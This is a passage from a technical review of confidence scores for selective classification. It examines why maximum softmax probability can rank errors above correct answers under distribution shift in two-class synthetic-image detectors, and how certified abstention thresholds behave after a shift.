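With two classes, MSP (M) rises with the logit gap (g), and so do four of the alternatives. The logit margin is the gap itself, and the softmax margin is 2M − 1, which rises with M. The negative entropy and the negative Gini index also rise with M whenever the logits differ, because M is then above 0.5 and both derivatives are positive. The derivative with respect to M is ln(M/(1 − M)) = g for the negative entropy and 4M − 2 for the negative Gini index. As the gap goes from 1.5 to 3, the softmax margin rises from 0.64 to 0.91, the negative entropy from −0.48 to −0.19 and the negative Gini index from −0.30 to −0.09.

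All five scores therefore put any two images in the same order, and their risk-coverage curves are identical. In Zheng and Seidman's results, all five had an AURC of 0.7276 for the ResNet50 under blur and 0.6535 for the Swin-T, and they also matched to four decimals on every other shift. Because the scores have to match, their agreement isn't additional evidence for the inversion.

The poor ranking is unlikely to come from very high MSPs being rounded to exactly 1. If rounding had created many ties between correct and wrong predictions, the logit margin, which has no such ceiling, would probably have had a different AURC.

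### When max logit and energy differ

Max logit also depends on the mean of the two logits, which doesn't affect the softmax values. An image with logits of 3 and −1 has a gap of 4 and a max logit of 3. One with logits of 5 and 3 has a gap of 2 and a max logit of 5, so MSP and max logit rank these images in opposite orders. If every image had the same mean logit, the two scores would give the same ranking.

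The mean logit should vary little because of how the training loss changes the weights. The gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the two logits are always equal and opposite, so each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the two sets of final-layer weights by equal and opposite amounts. The sum of the weights, which determines the mean logit for given features, therefore stays at its random starting value, or shrinks if training penalizes large weights. Cattelan and Silva found that the logits already averaged close to zero in all but a few of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested.

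For the ResNet50 under blur, max logit had an AURC of 0.7271, almost the same as MSP. Its AURC differed from MSP's by at most 0.0052 on any of the six shifts. The Swin-T's results varied more:

| Swin-T test images | AURC of MSP | AURC of max logit |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.6535 | 0.6007 |
| Low resolution | 0.4167 | 0.3967 |
| FGSM | 0.3023 | 0.3022 |
| JPEG | 0.1857 | 0.1899 |
| Unseen generators | 0.3480 | 0.3737 |
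| Unseen subjects | 0.0047 | 0.0059 |
| Even mixture | 0.3347 | 0.2868 |

The Swin-T's mean logit evidently contained some useful information about errors on blurred images and in the mixture, but using it made the ranking worse on unseen generators. Even under blur, max logit was worse than a random score. Its AURC of 0.6007 was about seven standard errors above the error rate of 0.495. However, at this error rate a score can have an AURC as high as 0.627 without ranking errors above correct answers in most pairs, so this result doesn't prove that the ranking was inverted.

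Zheng and Seidman didn't test the energy score. With two classes, this score exceeds the max logit by −ln M, where M is the max softmax probability. That difference is between 0 and 0.69, so the two scores can rank a pair of images in different orders only if the images' max logits are less than 0.69 apart.

### Temperature scaling with two classes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T. Engineers usually choose the T that minimises cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training. Confidences fall when T is above 1 and rise when it is below 1.

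With two classes, temperature scaling divides the gap g by T. Dividing every image's gap by the same positive number keeps the images in the same order, so the ranking is unchanged for MSP and the four equivalent scores. It is also unchanged for max logit, because z₁ becomes z₁/T. Zheng and Seidman left temperature scaling out of their experiments for this reason. The ranking by energy, however, can depend on T even with two classes.

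Temperature scaling can calibrate the invented detector from earlier almost perfectly without repairing its ranking. The detector's logit gaps average 4 for correct predictions and 5 for wrong ones, and its average MSP is about 0.98, but its accuracy is 50%. Suppose an engineer fits the temperature T on labelled images from the same shifted distribution. Because the wrong predictions have the larger gaps, cross-entropy keeps falling as T increases, so the best T is infinite. At T = 100, typical MSPs are 0.510 for correct predictions and 0.512 for wrong ones, which are close to the detector's accuracy, but its failure AUROC is still 0.24.

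Isotonic regression, another common method, maps the original confidences to new ones using the best-fitting function that never decreases. If accuracy falls steadily as confidence rises, this function is a flat line at the overall accuracy. Every image then gets the same confidence, which removes the inversion but leaves no ranking.

### Why scale matters with more classes

With more than two classes, MSP depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others:

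MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) + exp(−(z₁ − z₃)/T) + …)

Changing T changes how much the different gaps count. Consider two images and four classes:

| Image | Gaps from the top logit | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 10 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.599 | 0.993 |

Image A has one class close behind its top class, and image B has three that are slightly further behind. At temperature T = 1, B's three competitors together take more probability from the top class than A's one does, so B has the lower confidence. At T = 0.25, the closest competitor matters most, so A has the lower confidence.

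Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with points in a plane, drawn from four equally common classes. Each class had a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, centred in a different quadrant at a distance of 1 from the origin. The best classifier predicts a point's class from its quadrant. The researchers multiplied this classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, which is equivalent to using temperatures of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. None of these changes altered a prediction, but the risk-coverage curve for MSP was different each time. The curves for negative entropy and for a score equivalent to the negative Gini index also changed. As the scale increased, all three curves approached that of the logit margin.

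They proved that this happens in general when no two logits are equal. As the scale λ increases, MSP behaves like

exp(−exp(−λ(z₁ − z₂)))

which depends only on the gap between the top two logits. The third-largest logit drops out because its term in the MSP formula is smaller than the runner-up's by a factor of exp(λ(z₂ − z₃)), which grows without limit.

At the other extreme, when λ is close to zero, MSP is approximately (1 + λ(z₁ − mean logit))/K for K classes, so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean logit. With two classes, that excess is half the gap between the two logits, so both extremes give the same order.

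### Scores that do not depend on scale

Liang and colleagues conclude that comparisons between softmax scores are unreliable, because rescaling the logits can improve or worsen a score's results. They propose two scores whose rankings stay the same when all the logits are rescaled. The confidence margin is the same as the logit margin. The geometric margin divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the final layer, then takes the difference between the two largest results.

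In the four-class example, MSP at the original scale mostly rejected points near the origin, where all four classes meet. The margin rejected points near any decision boundary and had the better risk-coverage curve. It stayed better when the researchers moved each point randomly by up to 0.5 in each direction. When they raised the limit to 2, the classes mixed thoroughly and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this case less worrying because nobody would deploy a classifier that works so badly. But an operator may deploy a detector that works well on sharp images and only later receive blurred ones.

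With the four distributions in this example, a temperature of 0.15, which multiplies the logits by about 6.7, makes the softmax values equal to the true posteriors. By Chow's argument, MSP is then the best possible score, so the margin can't beat it. The researchers didn't try scales above 4. In real networks, nobody knows the true posteriors, and there may be no single scale that reproduces them, so the margin can still be the safer choice.

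With two classes, the confidence margin is one of the five equivalent scores and had the same AURC of 0.7276 under blur. The geometric margin would also give the same ranking if the two weight vectors had the same length.

### How much temperature scaling helps in practice

Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. They define the selective-classification gap at a given coverage as the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve minus the accuracy the model achieves. Averaged over all coverages, this gap equals the excess AURC. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. They explain that it can reorder predictions when there are more than two classes, but that the benefit is inherently limited. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced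 the gap most.

Cattelan and Silva found a much larger benefit for some ImageNet classifiers. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, MSP had a normalised AURC of 0.44. Choosing T to minimise cross-entropy lowered it to 0.35, and choosing T to minimise AURC lowered it to 0.20. The logit margin, which needs no tuning, gave 0.19. For an older network, VGG16, MSP scored 0.184, and neither way of choosing T improved it. The logit margin was worse, at 0.205.

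They attribute the large gains to underconfidence. Some classifiers spread too much probability over classes that are very unlikely to be correct, and a low temperature reduces the influence of those classes. A two-class detector has only one class besides the predicted one, so it has no such spread to correct. Rescaling also raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's failure AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86, which shows that it can improve a ranking that is already better than chance. This result doesn't show that rescaling can repair an inverted ranking.

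### One direction out of 768

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, trace MSP's limitations to how it summarises a network's features. One of the networks they studied is ViT-B/16, an image transformer whose final layer receives 768 features. To first order, a small change in those features changes MSP by the sum of each feature's change multiplied by MSP's rate of change with respect to that feature. The 768 rates define a single direction, and a small change in any of the 767 independent directions perpendicular to it leaves MSP the same to first order.

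Shin and Kim describe the argument as local because the important direction varies from one input to another when there are many classes. With two classes, the direction is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This is the same for every image, so the argument applies everywhere, and even a large change perpendicular to that direction leaves MSP exactly the same.

The figure of 767 is not in itself evidence that MSP is a poor score, because any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number has the same property, including a perfect one. The argument shows that other directions could contain information that MSP lacks, but not that they do or which ones would help. Shin and Kim therefore call this only a necessary condition for a useful additional score, and they look for such a score in experiments with hidden features.

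Missing information also can't explain an inverted ranking by itself. If the real and synthetic images differed only in directions that don't affect MSP, the risk-coverage curve would be flat, as it is when blur erases a cue completely. In an inverted ranking, MSP depends on a difference between the classes, but with the wrong sign.

The ResNet50's failure AUROC under blur was at most 0.30, below the chance level of 0.5, so at least part of the problem was that its confidence score had the wrong sign. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature can't reverse the score's sign.

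### What p-norm does with two classes

Cattelan and Silva's best method, p-norm normalisation, subtracts the mean logit from every logit, divides the results by their p-norm and uses the largest result as the confidence. The p-norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. A larger p gives more weight to the largest numbers, and the user chooses p by testing a few values on labelled images. The method lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC to 0.17, and 58 of the 84 classifiers improved considerably.

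With two classes, subtracting the mean leaves g/2 and −g/2. Their p-norm is 2^(1/p) × g/2, so the score is

(g/2) / (2^(1/p) × g/2) = 2^(−1/p)

The gap cancels, so every image gets the same confidence whatever its logits. With p = 2, that confidence is 0.707. Any other score computed from the normalised logits is also constant.

Zheng and Seidman nevertheless report p-norm AURCs that vary widely, and they describe the method as centring followed by normalisation, as defined above. Under blur, the ResNet50's AURC fell from 0.7276 with MSP to 0.5144 with p-norm, which is a large drop but still higher than the roughly 0.495 that a constant score in random order would give. The other values are harder to explain, because several are far below the error rate.

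Ties are a possible explanation. The published pseudocode sorts the images by confidence but has no rule for ties, so if the score is constant, the order depends on rounding errors and the order of the files. Suppose the files list all the real images first and the detector's only errors are synthetic images that it classifies as real. Every error is then in the second half of the list. If the errors are evenly spread through that half, the AURC is r(1 − ln 2), or about 0.307 times the error rate r. The last column below gives this value for the ResNet50.

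| Test images | Error rate | Published p-norm AURC | AURC if real images come first (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.4783 | 0.1453 | 0.147 |
| Unseen generators | 0.4850 | 0.1540 | 0.149 |
| Unseen subjects | 0.0732 | 0.0247 | 0.022 |
| FGSM | 0.4767 | 0.1747 | 0.146 |
| Low resolution | 0.5000 | 0.4834 | 0.153 |
| Blur | 0.4950 | 0.5144 | 0.152 |

The first three values match closely, and errors on about 4% of the real images would account for the FGSM value. The Swin-T's results are also close for JPEG and unseen generators, but its FGSM value would require errors on about 18% of the real images. File order may therefore plausibly explain the apparent improvements, but this is unproven. The software may also have differed from the published description. For instance, if it left out the centring step, the score would not be constant. Printing a few of the scores would show whether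 they were all the same.

The low-resolution and blur values fit this pattern only if the detector's errors were spread over both classes. Under blur, the ResNet50 would have had to misclassify about 52% of the real images and 47% of the synthetic ones, which would contradict the inference from its inverted ranking that its predictions had collapsed. If the blurred files were in mixed order instead, a constant score would give an AURC near the error rate whether or not the predictions had collapsed.

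## How often does this happen in other classifiers?

In published tests of image classifiers with ten or more classes, maximum softmax probability (MSP) usually gets worse at ranking correct answers above errors when the images change, but it still does better than chance. The clearest exceptions are deliberate attacks on the classifier. These tests don't include two-class detectors, so it is much less certain how often MSP does worse than chance for them.

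### Corrupted images

Kalita and Singh tested 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. MSP had a failure AUROC of 0.920 on the original images and 0.835 on the corrupted images, pooled over all corruptions and strengths. The second figure is clearly worse but far above chance.

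The paper doesn't break down MSP's results by corruption, but it gives some figures for the logit margin, which performed almost the same as MSP on the original images. The logit margin's failure AUROC fell from 0.921 on those images to 0.753 under noise. On average, the ranking didn't invert, even though the networks' average confidence on noisy images was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

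Kalita and Singh also took four networks trained on ImageNet, retrained only the final layer of each on CIFAR-10, and made their own corrupted images. MSP's failure AUROC was 0.883 on the original images and 0.815 on the corrupted ones.

Shin and Kim ran a larger test with ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions at five strengths, computed the failure AUROC for each of the 75 combinations, and averaged the results within four groups of corruptions. The "digital" group includes JPEG compression.

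| Network | Original images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Blur lowered the average by only 0.02 to 0.05. The two architectures in Zheng and Seidman's experiment, where blur inverted the ranking, were also a ResNet-50 and a small Swin transformer, so neither type of network necessarily fails this way.

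Corruption lowered the failure AUROC more for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their AUROCs were about 0.88 on the original images, 0.78 to 0.79 under blur, and 0.67 to 0.71 under noise.

Rabanser and Papernot treat distribution shift as a separate source of the gap between a classifier's selective accuracy and that of a perfect ranking. A wider gap under shift is not evidence of inversion, because lower accuracy widens the gap even if the ranking is just as good. For example, at 50% coverage, ranking at random leaves a gap of 20 percentage points if the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 50 points if it is right half the time.

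### Unusual photographs and drawings

Shin and Kim also tested the five ImageNet classifiers on three datasets without artificial corruptions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. ObjectNet contains photographs taken under controlled but unusual conditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

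| Network | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Swin-B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Each of these figures comes from a single set of images, so averaging over strengths or corruptions can't hide an inversion. The ResNet-50 came closest to chance on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was probably about 4%. Shin and Kim don't report that accuracy, but several other scores with a failure AUROC near 0.5 had an excess AURC of about 0.13 on these images. A random score has that excess AURC when accuracy is about 4% or about 85%, and only 4% is plausible for photographs selected to cause mistakes. Even with so few correct answers, MSP still tended to be slightly higher for them than for the errors.

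Some other scores did invert the ranking on the same benchmarks. For the ResNet-50, a score called ReAct, which computes the logits from modified features, had average failure AUROCs of 0.24 to 0.25 on the four groups of corruptions. For the ViT-B/16, two scores based on distances between features also fell below 0.5 on all four groups. Rankings can therefore invert on these benchmarks, so the test images alone don't explain MSP's better results.

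### Mixtures of ordinary and shifted images

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) combined ordinary ImageNet images with shifted ones to imitate a deployed system that receives both. They tested CLIP, which compares an image with a short description of each class, and two conventional classifiers trained with labels, EVA and a ResNet50. The table gives the normalised AURC of MSP, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes, and the corrupted images had the strongest of five corruption levels.

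| Test images | CLIP | EVA | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet only | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| With ImageNetV2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| With sketches | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| With corrupted images | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

None of these values is close to 1, and some are lower with the shifted images included. But MSP can rank a mixture well without ranking the shifted images well. The classifier gets most ordinary images right and most corrupted ones wrong, so if MSP is higher on the ordinary images, the mixture will look well ranked even if the order among the corrupted images is random.

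The ResNet50's figures imply error rates of about 27% on ordinary images and 74% on corrupted ones, assuming that each kind made up half the mixture. If MSP had ranked every ordinary image ahead of every corrupted one and ordered the corrupted images at random, the mixture's AURC would have been about 0.255. The published value was lower, at 0.226, so MSP probably ranked the corrupted images better than chance as well. The same calculation for sketches gives about 0.26, compared with a published value of 0.234.

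This result also shows that low accuracy doesn't always invert the ranking. The ResNet50 was wrong on roughly three out of four corrupted images, far more often than Zheng and Seidman's detectors were on blurred ones, but its confidence still helped distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

### Could the averages hide inverted rankings?

An average failure AUROC well above 0.5 can include some tests below 0.5, and the further the average has fallen, the more there can be. For blur, Shin and Kim averaged 20 tests per network, covering four kinds of blur at five strengths. If no test had a higher AUROC than the original images, at most two of the 20 could have been below 0.5 for the ResNet-50, and at most one for each of the other four networks. Even that many is unlikely, because a network with an AUROC below 0.5 at one strength would probably also have a low AUROC at the next lower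 strength, which would reduce the average further.

More scores could have been below 0.5 on CIFAR-100, where one of the two networks averaged 0.67 over 15 noise tests. By the same reasoning, as many as eight of those tests could have been slightly below 0.5. Nothing in the paper indicates that any were, but the average doesn't rule it out.

Pooling the images before computing one AUROC can hide even more. Suppose half of a test set has mild corruption and the classifier gets 95% of it right, while the other half has severe corruption and the classifier gets 20% right. Suppose too that every mildly corrupted image gets more confidence than every severely corrupted one, but that within each half every error gets more confidence than every correct answer, the worst possible order. The pooled failure AUROC is still 0.78, because most of the correct answers are in the mild half and most of the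 errors are in the severe half.

Kalita and Singh describe their figure of 0.835 as pooled over corruptions and strengths. If they combined the images before calculating it, such differences between groups could explain part of the apparent success. Shin and Kim calculated each AUROC separately before averaging, so their figures don't have this problem.

An operator may not care where a good ranking comes from if the images in use have the same mixture. But a camera with a dirty lens could send just blurred images for weeks, and then only the ranking among blurred images matters.

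### Attacks that invert the ranking

Kalita and Singh also attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent. It changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss, and keeps the total change to any pixel within a fixed limit. FGSM, the attack in Zheng and Seidman's experiment, takes only one such step.

The attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the originals. When the attack was limited to 2/255 of the brightness range, the original image had the higher MSP in only 37% of pairs. When the limit was 8/255, this fell to 2%. On a mixture of original images and images attacked at the lower limit, MSP had a failure AUROC of 0.32.

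They then measured the ranking among attacked images alone, using four of the networks. In some versions of this test, the attacker also tried to keep the new prediction stable under small changes, such as a slight rotation, to evade a detector that flags unstable predictions. Giving more weight to stability made the attack less successful.

| Limit on pixel change | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | MSP failure AUROC |
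|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.43 |

When nearly every attack succeeds, few correct predictions remain to compare with the errors, so the two lowest values are uncertain. The value of 0.23 is stronger evidence because 30% of those attacks failed to change the prediction.

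This kind of attack inverts the ranking because it lowers the signed margin of every image, whether or not the prediction changes. The signed margin is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. If the attack lowers every margin by 4, images with original margins of 1, 2 and 5 end up at −3, −2 and 1. The first two are now wrong, and both have more confidence than the third, which is still correct.

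Blur and noise may lower the margins of most images, but unlike the attacks, they aren't aimed at the boundary, so there is no reason to expect them to keep raising the logit of one particular wrong class. The attack results therefore prove that MSP's ranking can invert in a ten-class network, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens without an attacker.

### Why more classes might help

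Zheng and Seidman's detectors had two classes, whereas the classifiers that kept a useful ranking under corruption had between ten and 1,000. The number of classes may partly explain the difference in ranking.

With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other. If blur removes the traces that a detector associates with synthetic images, the detector may become more confident that the image is real. In an ImageNet classifier, losing the detail of a dog's fur doesn't favor any single class, because several breeds and perhaps a few other animals remain possible.

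More classes also make it harder for a guess to receive high confidence. If the largest logit is 3 above each of the others, the MSP is 0.95 with two classes, 0.69 with ten and only 0.02 with 1,000. An MSP below 0.5, which rates the answer as more likely wrong than right, is possible only with more than two classes.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The logit margin uses only the top two classes, so it should do worse than MSP if the other classes were what kept MSP useful. On Heng and Soh's mixture of ordinary and corrupted images, it did better than MSP for EVA, with a normalised AURC of 0.16 compared with 0.22. Kalita and Singh found only a small difference under their corruptions, with a failure AUROC of 0.807 for the margin and 0.815 for MSP.

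The gap between the top two logits may shrink when there are more classes. If an image were so degraded that its logits were independent random draws from one normal distribution, the average gap between the two largest would be 1.13 standard deviations with two classes, 0.54 with ten and about 0.3 with 1,000. With many classes, pure guesses would therefore tend to have small logit gaps and rank below answers based on real evidence.

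On a balanced test set, a two-class detector that collapses to giving every image the same answer is still right half the time, but a 1,000-class network that does so is right only once in 1,000 images. An operator of the 1,000-class network would notice the loss of accuracy long before the confidence ranking became important.

This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied the number of classes while keeping everything else the same. Detectors of synthetic images also differ from ImageNet classifiers in the features they use, and the faint traces left by a generator are probably easier to destroy or reverse than the shape of a dog. Having only two classes is also not enough to cause inversion, since Zheng and Seidman's own detectors ranked compressed images well.

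### Weak rankings and confident outliers

Even on familiar images, confidence can be a poor guide to errors without being inverted. Cattelan and Silva's EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, had a normalised AURC of 0.44. CLIP did worse in Heng and Soh's test, with 0.54 on ordinary ImageNet images. Using the logit margin instead of MSP lowered this to 0.25, so CLIP's logits contained much better information about its errors than MSP captured. Unless such a classifier is first tested on familiar images, a shift could seem to have caused a problem with its confidence that was already there.

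A score that separates errors from correct answers well overall can also do so less well among the most confident answers. Kalita and Singh measured this separately for predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, from networks with retrained final layers. Each run had about 600 such predictions, of which about 15 were wrong. The logit margin's failure AUROC was 0.773 on these predictions, compared with 0.874 on all predictions. The images were unaltered, so even without a shift, raising an already high threshold can help less than one would expect from the overall AUROC.

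Kalita and Singh's results also help explain why Liang and colleagues saw selective risk spike at low coverage when they mixed in images from unknown classes. Kalita and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. In 89% of pairs of a house number and a familiar image, the house number had the lower MSP. It had the higher MSP in the other 11%, so a few house numbers could be among the most confident answers even though most ranked low.

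### Text and medicine

Heng and Soh tested one text classifier, a small language model (DistilBERT) that they trained to classify Amazon reviews. MSP's normalised AURC was 0.37 on familiar reviews and 0.40 on a shifted test set, so the ranking got slightly worse but stayed far from random. This is a weak test of whether a ranking can invert, because the shift barely affected accuracy. The published figures imply that the error rate rose only from about 26% to 28%. Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work.

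The medical evidence in these papers is also limited. Kalita and Singh used OCTMNIST, a dataset of small retinal scans in four classes. Their networks with retrained final layers classified 62% to 65% of the test scans correctly. MSP had an average failure AUROC of 0.778, lower than the same networks' 0.883 on CIFAR-10 but well above chance. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues, which compared confidence scores on medical images under distribution shift and found that no single score was best in every setting. That finding doesn't show whether any of the rankings were inverted.

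In OCTMNIST, the proportions of the classes differ between the training and test sets. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. One of the networks recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable under small image changes as its other answers. Accuracy was also far below 50% for the blond men in Jones and colleagues' celebrity photographs, where abstaining made accuracy worse. Kalita and Singh don't report whether MSP similarly ranked wrong answers above correct ones on the drusen scans, and the overall failure AUROC of 0.778 would not show it.

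## What happens to a threshold chosen before the shift?

Operators usually choose a confidence threshold on labelled data before deployment and then keep it fixed. They can certify that the error rate among accepted answers will stay below a limit, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the labelled data. After a shift, the error rate can exceed that limit, and if errors now tend to get higher confidence than correct answers, raising the threshold increases the error rate further.

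### How to certify a threshold

Gogulapati wanted the CIFAR-10 classifier in *ShiftGuard* to get at most 5% of its accepted answers wrong. *ShiftGuard* uses the negative entropy of the softmax values as the confidence score and calibrates on 1,000 labelled images kept out of training.

One has to fix the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, then count the accepted images and the errors among them at each threshold. At the threshold Gogulapati chose, the classifier accepted 846 images and got 15 wrong, or 1.8%.

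That rate could be low by luck, so the next step is to compute an upper confidence bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which 15 or fewer errors among 846 images would still have a chosen small probability. If that probability is 5%, the bound is about 2.7%.

The bound then needs a correction, because someone who tries many thresholds will probably find one that looks good by chance. Gogulapati tried 21 thresholds for each of five scores and three calibration set sizes, 315 combinations in all. To keep the chance that any bound is too low to at most 5%, the correction divides that 5% by 315, which allows each bound a 0.016% chance of being too low. The correction raised the bound from about 2.7% to 4.03%, still below the 5% target.

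The procedure picks the passing threshold that accepts the most calibration images. This threshold accepted 84.82% of 10,000 test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

The correction increases the number of accepted calibration images a threshold needs to pass. Even a threshold with no errors needs 171 to certify a 5% limit across 315 combinations, compared with 59 when only a single threshold is tested. With 250 calibration images instead of 1,000, Gogulapati's coverage was 70.84%. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on every image.

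The certificate assumes that the calibration images and all future images are independent draws from one distribution. Despite its name, Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* reports tests only on clean images and doesn't claim that the certificates hold under shift.

### Accuracy, coverage and ranking can fail separately

A shift can lower accuracy among the answers above the threshold, change how many answers are above it, or invert the ranking. The following numbers are invented:

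| Situation | Coverage at the original threshold | Selective risk | Coverage at a higher threshold | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 80% | 2% | 60% | 1% |
| Accuracy falls | 80% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Coverage falls | 20% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Ranking inverts | 80% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

When only accuracy falls, the answers accepted at the original threshold are less accurate than intended, but raising the threshold still helps. When only coverage falls, the accepted answers are as reliable as before, but people or slower programs must handle four times as many inputs. Coverage can also rise. The adversarial images in Kalita and Singh's tests tended to get higher confidence than the originals, so a fixed threshold would accept more of them.

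Only the inverted ranking makes a higher threshold generally harmful. In the last row, raising the threshold rejects another 20% of the inputs, and the classifier was right on three quarters of those. An operator who notices more errors and raises the threshold would further increase the error rate among the accepted inputs.

Real shifts often combine these failures. Blur, for example, both lowered the accuracy of Zheng and Seidman's detectors and inverted their ranking.

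*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified thresholds under shift, using language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The thresholds were certified for a 10% error limit with 90% confidence. The calibration data included familiar tasks and two examples of shifted data, and the tests used other shifts, such as new subjects and changed class frequencies. With the largest option probability as the confidence score, the error rate exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. With a score trained to predict errors, it exceeded the limit in 3 to 5. If the guarantee had held under these shifts, the true error rate should have exceeded the limit in at most about three tests on average.

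### What unlabelled data can guarantee

Under covariate shift, a fixed classifier's chance of being wrong on any given input stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes. The density ratio describes this change by dividing the probability of an input under the new distribution by its probability under the old one.

Suppose this ratio is never above B. Anything that happened with some probability before the shift can then be at most B times as likely afterwards, including the event that the system accepts an input and gets it wrong. It follows that

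new selective risk ≤ B × (old share of inputs accepted and wrong) / (new coverage)

The operator can measure the new coverage without labels. In Gogulapati's test, the classifier accepted and misclassified 1.74% of all images. If coverage stayed the same after a shift, the selective risk would be at most 4.1% with a B of 2 and 20.5% with a B of 10.

Reweighting the calibration data gives a more precise answer if the operator knows the ratio for each input. Suppose the calibration set has 900 sharp images and 100 blurred ones, and half the images in the new stream are blurred. Each sharp image gets a weight of 0.56 and each blurred one a weight of 5. If the system accepted 800 sharp images with 8 errors and 50 blurred ones with 10 errors, the selective risk was 2.1% on the calibration set but would be 7.8% in the new stream. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026)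 uses such weights to control selective risk under covariate shift.

The weighted estimate depends heavily on those 50 blurred images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, note that weighting becomes unstable when density ratios are large or unbounded. If the calibration set had no blurred images, the ratio for a blurred image would be infinite, and no weighting could make up for the missing data.

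An operator may also want a minimum coverage, because a system can meet any error limit by answering almost nothing. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify that a system meets both an error limit and a minimum coverage, using labelled data from before the shift and unlabelled data from after it. They proved that when only an upper limit on the density ratio is known, no procedure can reliably certify both across all the shifts that limit allows, however much data it has. Extra assumptions about the form of the shift make certificates possible, but their practical method was very conservative. It certified 8 of 1,024 simulated cases, compared with 583 for a version given the exact weights. Neither version issued a false certificate. On a real shift between two collections of reading-comprehension questions, the method certified nothing.

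### Guarantees for arbitrary shifts

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that doesn't require any limit on the density ratio. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier, then searches for another that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many unlabelled test inputs. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

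This requires strong assumptions. The correct label of an input must not change, and the true labelling rule must belong to a known family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, and a failure probability of δ, the bound depends on

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

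The system accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε of new inputs, and it rejects at most a fraction ε of familiar inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the error limit is about 57% even for a simple family with VC dimension d = 10. A million examples of each kind would lower it to about 7%. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, so the formula guarantees almost nothing for them at realistic sample sizes.

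The guarantee also allows the system to reject more new inputs the more they differ from familiar ones. The rejection rate on new inputs is at most the rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If no training image is blurred, the algorithm may therefore reject every blurred image. The guarantee doesn't cap selective risk either, because the error rate it bounds is a share of all new inputs, not just the accepted ones. A system that accepts 2% of new inputs and gets every one wrong has an error rate of 2% on this measure.

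Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead gave abstention a fixed cost α, with an error costing 1. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the family that fits the training labels, and abstains so as to minimise the worst loss that any of them could imply. They also assume noiseless labels and a true rule within the family. The expected loss, including the cost of abstaining, is at most

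α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

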